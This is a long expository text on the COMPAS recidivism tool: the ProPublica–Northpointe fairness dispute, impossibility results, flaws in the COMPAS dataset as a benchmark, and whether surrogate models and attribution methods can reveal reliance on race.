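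### The error rates and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica measured errors by treating every score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. The table uses the larger version of the data. ProPublica published the counts and most of the rates, and the remaining figures can be calculated from the counts.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
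| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Positive prediction rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrest rate among the flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 67% |

Among people who were not rearrested, the tool had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The reporters also ran a regression to test whether race affected the score itself, but the error rates do not depend on that regression. Counting only scores of 8 or more as high risk lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

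Northpointe replied that the reporters had chosen the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again, and that likelihood was similar for both groups, at 63% and 59%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Predictive parity is closely related to calibration, which compares people at each score instead of everyone above a cut-off. Other critics of the investigation found that the tool was also calibrated.

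### Why both sides can be right

The two sides agreed on most of the numbers. Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from predictive parity when police rearrest a larger share of one group (a higher base rate).

Suppose that p is the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the rearrest rate among the flagged. In a group of N people, police rearrest pN, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them correctly. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people not rearrested, (1 − p)N, gives

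FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ as well. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Rearrest rate among the flagged | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
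| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 160 of 600, or 27% |

The tool could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by wrongly flagging another 80 people. But then 240 of the 480 people flagged in group B would be rearrested, so a flag would mean a 50% risk of rearrest in group B and a 60% risk in the other group.

The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward County the base rates can account for. If white defendants had the Black defendants' base rate of 51%, but kept their own false negative rate and their own rearrest rate among those flagged, their false positive rate would rise from 23% to 38%, closing more than two thirds of the gap with the Black defendants' 45%.

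Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, rearrested people have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who were not rearrested. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

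A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If u is the average score of the people who are rearrested and v the average score of the rest, then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to

v / (1 − u) = p / (1 − p).

If u and v are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must match. The only exception is perfect prediction, where u = 1 and v = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment.

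The theorems do not settle which measure a court should care about. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra penalty of 12 months, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who were not rearrested, even though the flag indicated nearly the same risk of rearrest in both groups.

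The dispute was entirely about disparity between groups, which can arise even when a model doesn't use race. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model that used only age was as unfair as the COMPAS tool by ProPublica's measure.

### How the data became a benchmark

ProPublica published its data and code, and the argument about its findings made both famous. The data were free, described real people and included their race and sex. By 2019 they had become a standard test for new fairness methods.

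In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted the datasets used in 558 articles on fairness from seven major conferences and a set of workshops between 2014 and June 2021. They found 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. Adult appeared 118 times, COMPAS 81 times and German Credit 35 times.

Habit explains much of this concentration. Influential early papers used these datasets, so anyone comparing a new method with the old ones had to use them too. According to *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, computer science reviewers may reject a paper that omits a common benchmark. Authors also sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers with a new experiment, so they use whatever free dataset about people they can find.

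Adult and German Credit also appear in many papers on feature attribution, and each has faults that bear on a ranking.

The Adult dataset contains answers from 48,842 people to a March 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Fabris and colleagues see little social use in that prediction, and they point out that accuracy and fairness depend heavily on the income threshold. About 7% of the records have missing values, but trained interviewers collected the data, and respondents reported their own race and sex.

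German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers at a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The task is to predict who repaid on time. The bank had already judged all the borrowers creditworthy, so the data exclude applicants it turned away. The sample also contains a disproportionate number of bad loans.

The worst problem with German Credit is its documentation. One column combines sex and marital status, and a single code in it covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. Nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column, yet many papers have extracted "sex" from it and treated it as a protected attribute. A ranking that places sex fifth in a German Credit model is ranking a mixture of sex and marital status. The documentation also reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Fabris and colleagues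 note that such a reversal leaves numerical results unchanged but can lead to odd explanations. An auditor using the published codes would interpret the sign of a "foreign worker" attribution backwards.

COMPAS compares well in some respects. It is more recent than the other two, and courts really do try to predict rearrest.

### One name, several prediction tasks

Papers that use "the COMPAS dataset" predict different outcomes. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) predicts rearrest within two years for 5,278 people. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the COMPAS tool's own risk score as the outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) lists a version with 14,797 rows and the target "High Risk". *Reranking individuals* (2024) describes the task in its text as predicting whether a defendant will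 reoffend, but its table of datasets lists the target as "Low risk".

The meaning of an attribution for race depends on what the classifier predicts. A classifier that predicts the COMPAS tool's score is a surrogate model, meaning it is fitted to imitate another model's outputs. If race gets a large attribution in this model, race helps predict the score from the available columns. This can happen even though the tool never receives race, because the public data lack so many of the tool's inputs.

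For example, suppose the tool gives everyone 4 points and adds 2 for people who say they find it hard to get a job. If 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants say this, their average scores are 5.2 and 4.6. If a researcher has data on race but not the answers to the job question, a surrogate model fitted to the scores will add 0.6 points for being Black, so it will rely directly on race even though the tool doesn't.

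If a classifier is trained to predict rearrest rather than to imitate COMPAS, a large attribution for race means that race helped predict whom the police would arrest again, given the other columns. The cause might be policing, poverty, or anything else that differs between the groups and is missing from the file. Northpointe's formula and judges' decisions play no part in this result unless the researcher includes the COMPAS score among the inputs.

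The inputs vary too. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses seven features: age, sex, prior offences, three juvenile offence counts and the degree of the charge. Race is not among them, yet four standard classifiers in the paper had demographic parity differences of 22 to 26 percentage points, with accuracies of 66% or 67%.

Readers often cannot tell which version of the data a paper used. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments from 142 publications, checking the articles, their appendices and any published code. For 47 experiments, they could not make even an educated guess about which attributes the researchers had treated as protected.

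### Rearrest, race and criminal history as measurements

Bao and colleagues argue that the COMPAS data are a poor benchmark even when researchers agree on the task. They find measurement problems in the outcome, the record of race and the inputs.

The COMPAS data uses rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Suppose half of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants commit a new offence, and police arrest 80% of the Black offenders but only 60% of the white ones. The data would then show rearrest rates of 40% and 30%. A classifier that receives race would learn this 10-point gap, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. An attribution for race would describe the classifier correctly, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the groups reoffend at different rates.

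Restricting the outcome to arrests for violent crime may not remove racial bias from the measure of offending. Some researchers have proposed these arrests as an unbiased measure, but Bao and colleagues cite work showing that the chance of arrest for a violent offence also varies with race. Surveys that ask people about their own offending can improve the measurement, but ProPublica's files contain no such surveys.

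Errors in the outcome also weaken fairness guarantees. A developer might adjust a classifier until it flags the same share of rearrested people in both groups. Fabris and colleagues point out that the training and test data contain the same distortion, so the test will show equal shares whether or not the classifier treats actual offenders equally.

Officials, not defendants, record race. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers described the same people inconsistently in every group except those designated as Black. The Florida files also treat Hispanic as a race, although US statistics usually count it as an ethnicity, and they have no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Such mislabelling usually weakens the statistical link between race and the outcome, so race could rank lower in an attribution ranking than it would with accurate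 labels.

Criminal history is a deeper problem for the ranking check. The number of prior arrests is one of the strongest inputs in most models trained on COMPAS data, and it reflects earlier policing. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who said that three prior arrests meant little for a Black man, because the police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, but would have been a bad sign for a white man. A model can therefore rely heavily on a proxy for race even if the ranking puts prior arrests first and race near the bottom. Some researchers nevertheless use criminal history as a neutral baseline. For example, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) treats the number of prior offences as a relatively fair feature.

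The data also have a selection problem. Defendants in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again, so outcomes are informative only for those whom a judge released. Fabris and colleagues report that the data do not clearly indicate who was detained before trial. If judges detained Black and white defendants at different rates for similar conduct, the defendants with usable outcomes would differ between the groups in ways the data do not record.

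### Distance from court practice

Benchmark experiments usually end with a prediction, but in court a judge may ignore the prediction, so a fairer score may not produce fairer decisions. Bao and colleagues describe how much discretion remains. Local authorities decide which scores lead to which recommendation, and the probability of rearrest for people labelled "high risk" ranges from 10% to 42% across risk tools. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically, but most places leave the final decision to the judge. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendation more often for Black defendants.

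The two-year window does not match the bail decision either. A judge setting bail needs to know what might happen before the trial, but ProPublica's outcome also counts arrests made after the case closed. The reporters chose two years because Northpointe's own guide gives that period for its recidivism score, so the window suits a test of the company's claims better than a test of bail decisions.

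Some experiments ignore what the COMPAS labels mean for defendants. One member of the group had reviewed several manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for the defendant, because the dataset codes rearrest as the "positive" label. Readers can misinterpret a positive attribution in the same way.

### The two-year cut-off error

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file mistakenly includes people assessed after April 1, 2014. ProPublica's criminal records end on April 1, 2016, so those people could not have been followed for two years.

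ProPublica required two full years of follow-up only for people who were not rearrested within two years. It kept everyone who was rearrested within that time, however late their assessment. As a result, the file has 3,251 people with a new arrest within two years when it should have 2,253, an excess of 998 recidivists.

Removing the extra people cuts the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table gives Barenstein's figures for the tool's scores by race, using the same cut-off as before.

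| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Rearrest rate among the flagged | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

Correcting the mistake leaves the false positive rates unchanged, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the mistake added no such people. The false negative rates barely move, because the extra recidivists had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, since the gap in rearrest rates among flagged defendants grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6. The fairness measures still conflict, because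 the base rates still differ by about 12 or 13 points.

The error's effect on a COMPAS-trained model depends on the model's inputs. Correcting it removes 15% of the Black defendants and 13% of the white ones, which is unlikely to move race far in a ranking. But a model trained on the uncorrected file will overestimate everyone's probability of rearrest, and if its inputs include a date, its predictions can also rely on the error. Everyone in that file who was assessed after April 1, 2014 was rearrested, so the assessment date could rank near the top and push race down purely because of how ProPublica assembled the file. *tensorFM* (2026), which uses COMPAS data as an ordinary test of prediction, lists the offence date among the fields. If its records come from the uncorrected file, that date would carry much of the same signal.

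Barenstein noticed other oddities, including 756 people whom ProPublica dropped without explanation. He also doubted that the cut-off error mattered much in practice, since Northpointe is unlikely to have made the same mistake when it built the tool. But Northpointe had used ProPublica's files in its own reply without spotting the error, as had a group of academic critics.

Despite this warning, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes COMPAS and four other datasets as well established and in no need of further cleaning for fairness research.

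### When a flawed dataset can still compare methods

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) defends continued use of the COMPAS data. It accepts the criticisms by Bao and colleagues, but it improves on a method that earlier researchers had demonstrated on COMPAS data, so it reports COMPAS results purely as a technical comparison with theirs. It warns that the data contain no reliable record of who reoffended.

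This defence works for claims about what a method does to a given table of numbers. If two algorithms receive the same rows, inputs and target, a researcher can establish which one produces a smaller gap in predictions at the same accuracy. The answer is correct for that table even if the target column measures policing more than crime. For example, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset to illustrate an equation that links accuracy to several kinds of unfairness. The equation is derived mathematically, so the data need only be a realistic example, and the paper takes all four datasets from a standard software package so that others can repeat the calculation.

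The defence fails if the comparison is not like for like. Results for rearrest cannot be compared with results for the tool's score, and different ways of cleaning the data can also change which method appears to perform best. Simson and colleagues showed that choices such as dropping small minorities affect both fairness measures and the comparison between models.

Results on COMPAS can also depend on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual classifiers trained on common fairness datasets can have radically different error rates for each group. Combining the predictions of many models on COMPAS data shrank the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%, well below what much of the literature reports. If two methods are compared using only a handful of training runs, the difference between them may therefore be due to chance.

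The COMPAS data also can't support conclusions about defendants or courts. Equalising error rates on ProPublica's table does not show that a method makes bail decisions fairer.

COMPAS data can show that two attribution methods rank the inputs of the same classifier differently, but not which ranking correctly explains an association between race and rearrest, because nobody knows the true causes. Hooker and Mentch could tell that permutation importance had ranked inputs wrongly only because they had simulated the data and knew each input's effect.

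### Current use and proposed replacements

COMPAS remains common in studies of software fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS. The next most used dataset, a US survey of medical spending, has 17.

Some recent work studies the COMPAS tool itself instead of using the data as a generic test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examines whether COMPAS scores measure the risk of reoffending or do little more than pick out young defendants. Bao and colleagues criticize papers that add a COMPAS experiment to promote a new algorithm, so their criticisms apply less to this kind of research. They do not ask researchers to abandon criminal justice data.

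For general tests of algorithms, they recommend well-designed simulations. These suit the ranking check particularly well because a researcher can build one classifier that uses race directly, another that uses a proxy and a third that uses neither, and then see whether the rankings distinguish them. But the simulation's designer also decides how race relates to the other variables, so a check that works on simulated data may not work on real records.

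Fabris and colleagues suggest choosing real data to fit the question, and they briefly describe more than 200 datasets. The two datasets usually used alongside COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, both have corrected or newer versions. South German Credit fixes the faulty codes in the first, and researchers published more recent census data in 2021 as an alternative to the second. Both are still the same kind of data as the originals. South German Credit, for example, still describes loans from the 1970s and still lacks the borrowers' sex.

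Recidivism has no equally simple substitute dataset. The survey lists several others, including probation records and state court cases, and Zaccour and colleagues used parole data from Georgia. Larger or better documented datasets can avoid ProPublica's processing errors. But Bao and colleagues warn that probation and parole data have similar problems with the outcome, because officers watch some people more closely than others and can send them back to prison for breaking the rules of their release.

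*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studies how people make parole decisions, using synthetic versions of criminal histories from the COMPAS data. It assigns each synthetic history equally to every protected group, with the same outcome, so if participants treat two profiles with the same history differently, the criminal record cannot be the reason. This also makes the profiles unsuitable for testing whether a ranking can detect proxies, because criminal history no longer carries any information about race.

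## Can the check show whether the COMPAS tool itself relies on race?

If Northpointe's documentation is correct, race is not an input to the COMPAS tool, so the tool cannot rely on race directly. It could still rely on proxies for race through its questionnaire. According to ProPublica, the questionnaire asks, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail or prison.

Outsiders cannot run the usual ranking check on a tool like COMPAS, because they cannot query it with altered inputs and have only the scores it has already given. Many auditors therefore fit a surrogate model to those scores, using whatever columns they have, and rank the surrogate's inputs instead.

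*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) follows this approach. It fits boosted decision trees to predict which defendants received a low COMPAS score and computes SHAP values for the trees. Given one defendant with a low score and one with a higher score, the trees put them in the right order 83% of the time. The paper also shuffles a copy of the race column among the defendants to show how much attribution a meaningless column would get. If the real race column gets more than the shuffled copy, race helps to predict the score, but we can't tell why from this comparison.

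### Two reasons a surrogate may use race when the tool does not

One reason is a missing input, such as the job question in the previous section's example. The imaginary tool there adds 2 points for defendants who find it hard to get a job, while a surrogate without that question instead adds 0.6 points for Black defendants. This coefficient is wrong as a description of direct reliance on race, but it is still a useful clue to proxy reliance, because answers to the job question are correlated with race.

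The other reason is that the surrogate has every input but gets the shape of an effect wrong. Suppose another tool uses only age, and gives 8 points at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. A court sees 100 Black defendants, half aged 20 and half aged 40, and 100 white defendants, half aged 30 and half aged 40. A researcher assumes that each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The best-fitting surrogate is then

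score = 12.8 − 0.28 × age + 0.6 × (Black).

| Defendants | Tool's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 20 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Black, aged 40 | 2 | 2.2 |
| White, aged 30 | 4 | 4.4 |
| White, aged 40 | 2 | 1.6 |

A straight line through these scores is too low at age 20 and too high at age 30. All the 20-year-olds are Black and all the 30-year-olds are white, so adding points for being Black corrects part of the error. If the researcher had allowed a separate value for each age, the surrogate would have matched the tool exactly and race would have had a coefficient of zero.

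Both surrogates add 0.6 points for being Black, but only the job-question tool uses a proxy that the researcher has overlooked. The researcher cannot distinguish the two situations by the coefficient alone.

*Variable importance without impossible data* avoids surrogates by applying cohort Shapley directly to the tool's errors, measured as the actual outcome minus a yes-or-no prediction. On average, learning that a defendant is Black lowers the expected difference by 3.6 percentage points, and learning that a defendant is white raises it by 5.4 points. The tool therefore overestimates Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. But a tool that used only age could also produce a group disparity like this.

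### ProPublica's regression

In 2016, ProPublica fitted its own surrogate, a logistic regression to predict which of 6,172 defendants had received a medium or high score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age band, number of priors, the degree of the charge, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. The coefficient for being Black was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other inputs.

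In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or about 1.6. The 45% figure applies to the regression's baseline group, which consists of men aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later arrest. In this group, the predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% for white men and 25.9% for Black men. For men under 25 who are otherwise the same, the same coefficient gives chances of 45% and 56%, so Black men are only 27% more likely to get a higher score.

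For the separate score for violent reoffending, the coefficient for being Black was 0.659, which the reporters translated into a 77% higher likelihood.

The reporters interpreted the regression much as an auditor interprets a ranking. They called age the most predictive factor and described race as "quite predictive". But the regression lacked nearly all of the questionnaire answers, so the coefficient for race could reflect any of them. It also included later arrests, which had not happened when the tool calculated the scores. Including them let the reporters compare people with the same later arrest outcome, but it made the regression a less faithful imitation of the tool.

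### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on their own version of the data and got a similar coefficient for being Black, 0.521. They argued that this coefficient could be an artefact of how the regression handled age, and looked for a way to isolate the tool's age term even though most of the other inputs were missing.

According to Northpointe's documentation, age and age at first arrest can lower a raw score, while every other input can only raise it. So among defendants of the same age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has the lowest value on every subscale. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the tool's age term, even if other inputs are missing or correlated with age.

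The lower edge was curved, although it would be a straight line if the effect of age were linear, as the documentation describes it. Rudin and colleagues approximated the curve for general reoffending with three straight pieces.

| Age | Change in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.032 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 |

They wrote that ProPublica had used a linear term for age, but its published regression divides age into three bands. Like a linear term, the bands get the shape of the age curve wrong. The regression treats ages 26 and 44 as identical, although the age term on the estimated curve falls by 0.74 between them, about half of its total fall between ages 20 and 60. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so Black defendants in the middle band were probably younger on average than white defendants in that band, and the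 coefficient for race would have absorbed some of the effect of age.

### What remains after subtracting age

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from the defendant's ages and criminal history, with and without race. The table shows the typical size of the prediction errors (root mean square error), in raw-score points.

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
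|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by about 1.5% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues hypothesised that the tool depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

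The small improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. For the imaginary tool with the job question, if the two groups are the same size, the typical error is 0.995 points for a surrogate that ignores race and 0.949 points for one that uses it. Using race therefore reduces the error by less than 5%, even though all the variation in the tool's scores comes from a question associated with race. The improvement is small because answers vary much more within each group than between groups.

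The models without race still had criminal history, which is correlated with race in these data, so they had some of the information that race carries.

To estimate the age curve, the researchers assumed that the tool adds up separate contributions from its inputs, and that most ages include someone with the lowest value on every subscale. They could check these assumptions only partly, confirming the second for criminal involvement but not for the subscales whose answers they lacked.

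Some evidence supports their interpretation. At many ages, several people had exactly the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if unseen answers were raising their scores by different amounts. Rudin and colleagues also tested whether the curve arose only because the data contain more young people, since larger groups tend to have more extreme values. They repeated the analysis with at most 150 people of each age, and the curve stayed almost the same.

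Criminal history still left much of the remainder unexplained. Rudin and colleagues suggested that missing questionnaire answers, errors in the data or errors in calculating the scores might account for it. They found one person with 40 prior charges who had the lowest possible score for violence. They also warned that if the tool gives little weight to criminal history, it may depend more on questions that reflect socioeconomic status. The tool could therefore be relying on proxies for race in the part of the score that they could not explain.

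They argued against ProPublica that an accurate surrogate that uses race does not prove that the tool depends on race, because another surrogate can be almost as accurate without it. By the same reasoning, an accurate surrogate that omits race does not prove that the tool is free of proxies for race. The analysis shows that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race other than through age and criminal history, but it does not rule out such dependence.

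Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is about 21 points, so they overstated their result when they described age as being as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. But they cite earlier work in which a simple model based on age and the number of priors was just as unfair as COMPAS. A tool can therefore produce the kind of gap ProPublica found without using the questions about jobs, schooling or family.

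### The range of reliance across good surrogates

Each surrogate described so far is one of many that fit the scores about equally well. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure what they call model class reliance, the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all the models in a class that fit well.

The calculation builds on model reliance, MR(f), their ratio of the error after switching to the original error. The auditor chooses a reference model and a tolerance ε, and keeps every model in the class whose error is at most ε above the reference model's. These models form the Rashomon set, R. Model class reliance is the range

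[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in R.

The job-question tool shows how wide this range can be. Suppose a researcher can use only race as an input and accepts surrogates whose squared error is up to 10% above the best possible. The three surrogates in the table have the same average score and differ only in how many more points they give to Black defendants than to white ones.

| Extra points for being Black | Squared error | Squared error after switching race | Ratio |
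|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

All three surrogates are accurate enough to qualify, and model class reliance is [1.00, 1.36]. An auditor who happened to fit the surrogate in the top row would conclude that race had no importance.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 Black and white defendants. They classed race and sex as "inadmissible" inputs, and age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony as "admissible" ones. They used 500 defendants to set up a flexible class of models and the other 2,873 to estimate the ranges. They set the tolerance at 10% of the error estimated on the 500.

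| Inputs switched together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Switching race and sex raises the error of any good surrogate in the class by at most 56%, while switching the admissible inputs raises it by at least 77%. In this sample, the admissible inputs as a group therefore rank above race and sex in every good surrogate, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none.

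To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, they had to assume that at least one good surrogate relies on race and sex as much as the tool relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. Nobody can check this assumption without access to the tool. It would be false for the job-question tool. That tool's scores vary only with the answer about jobs, but no good surrogate has a ratio for race above 1.36. This upper limit covers only a good surrogate's reliance on the recorded race column, and a tool could rely more heavily than that on an unrecorded answer.

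The ranges have other limits. The 56% reflects race and sex combined, because Fisher and colleagues switched the two together. Sex may account for some of it, since ProPublica's regression for the violence score gave women a coefficient of −0.729, slightly larger in magnitude than the coefficient for being Black. Fisher and colleagues also treat the number of priors as admissible, although they note that prior misdemeanour convictions may act as a proxy for race.

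The results also depend on the chosen class of models. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues used only linear models to estimate how much a curved relationship relied on a variable. Their intervals were dependable when the relationship was moderately curved but failed when it curved more strongly.

### When race can stand in for prior record

Model class reliance gives a separate range for each group of inputs, so it does not show whether a model that relies heavily on race relies less on something else. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) instead represents every good model as a point, with one coordinate for its reliance on each input. Together, these points form the cloud.

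They begin with a thought experiment. Suppose that people who have offended before are more likely to offend again, regardless of race or age, but that courts are more likely to convict people who are young or Black. Race, age and prior record would then carry overlapping information about past offending, so one good model might rely mainly on prior record and others mainly on race or age.

Dong and Rudin studied 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS data. Their models use age, race, sex, prior record, juvenile record and current charge to predict rearrest within two years. Because the models don't predict the COMPAS score, the results apply to models trained on the COMPAS data, not to the tool itself.

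Among good logistic regression models, the highest ratio was about 1.13 for prior record and about 1.05 for race. Some good models did not rely on race at all. In the models that relied most on race, the ratio for prior record was between about 1.025 and 1.075, so race could rank above prior record. Race mattered less in the models that relied most on prior record. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off.

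An auditor who examined only one of these models might therefore report that race was unimportant or that it outranked prior record, depending on which model the developers had chosen. Dong and Rudin suggest choosing a model that does not rely on race, if the set contains one, because the loss of accuracy would be small. But such a model may put more weight on prior record, which can itself be a proxy for race.

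The coding of the inputs may have affected the ranges. It recorded only whether a defendant was younger than 20 and whether they had any prior crimes. This discards most of the detail about age and criminal history, and race could have served as a proxy for some of it.

### Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fit two models with the same inputs, one to imitate the tool's scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Each model adds up a separate curve for each input, so it can capture a nonlinear effect of age. An auditor can then subtract one model's curve for race from the other's to see whether the tool's scores differ more by race than the outcomes do.

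The comparison can remove some of the effect of missing inputs. If difficulty finding a job raises both the score and the chance of rearrest, race will stand in for the missing answer in both models, and that part of race's effect can cancel out. It cancels completely only if the missing answer has the same effect on the score and the chance of rearrest.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the person's clothes. Given 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered the three weights correctly and assigned zero to all the others.

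They also examined a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The public data had 16 inputs, and the police said they used eight, which did not include race or sex. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the rest. The model of actual outcomes did give some importance to the unused inputs, so the surrogate did not ignore them merely because they were uninformative.

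These tests show that a surrogate can correctly identify the inputs to a secret score if the data contain them, but not that it can rule out proxies. If race has no effect in a surrogate, that means only that race adds nothing to the prediction of the score once the surrogate has the other inputs. One of those inputs could still be a proxy for race, as zip code is for the bank described earlier. The result is therefore not enough to support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the original model shows no racial bias.

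For COMPAS, the two models matched closely on the effect of prior arrests but not on the effect of race. The model of the scores assigned more risk to Black defendants and less to white defendants than the model of the outcomes did. It also assigned more risk to women and less to men. Tan and colleagues warned that the outcomes might themselves reflect discrimination, and they did not treat the racial gap as proof that COMPAS relies on race. Their possible explanations included inputs missing from the data and a simpler formula inside COMPAS.

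They also devised a test for missing inputs. If a tool uses an unrecorded input that helps predict the outcome, both models should tend to make larger errors for the same people. For the New York, Chicago and LendingClub scores, the two models' errors had almost no correlation. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests ProPublica's data lack important inputs.

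The surrogates also imitated COMPAS poorly. On the tool's scale of 1 to 10, the typical error was 2.11 points for a linear model, 2.01 for the model with separate curves and 2.02 for a random forest, so the more flexible surrogates were only slightly more accurate. According to *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018), small changes in the data can also greatly change a surrogate decision tree, so its explanation may not be reproducible.

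Data on more defendants would not make the imitation of COMPAS much more accurate. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people with COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, and adding them to the training data reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Auditors would probably need the missing questionnaire answers to imitate COMPAS much more closely.

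## What follows if race ranks high, or low?

An auditor cannot safely infer discrimination from a high rank for race, or its absence from a low one, though many do.

### A high attribution in a model of COMPAS scores

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* tests the hypothesis in its title on the boosted-tree surrogate for the COMPAS tool. In this surrogate, race has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the shuffled copy of the race column. Being white raises the predicted chance of a low risk score, and being Black lowers it.

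Race gets five times as much attribution as the meaningless copy, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be due to missing questionnaire answers.

The paper also translates three group fairness criteria into conditions on race's SHAP values. Two of these conditions use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one group's set of values into the other's.

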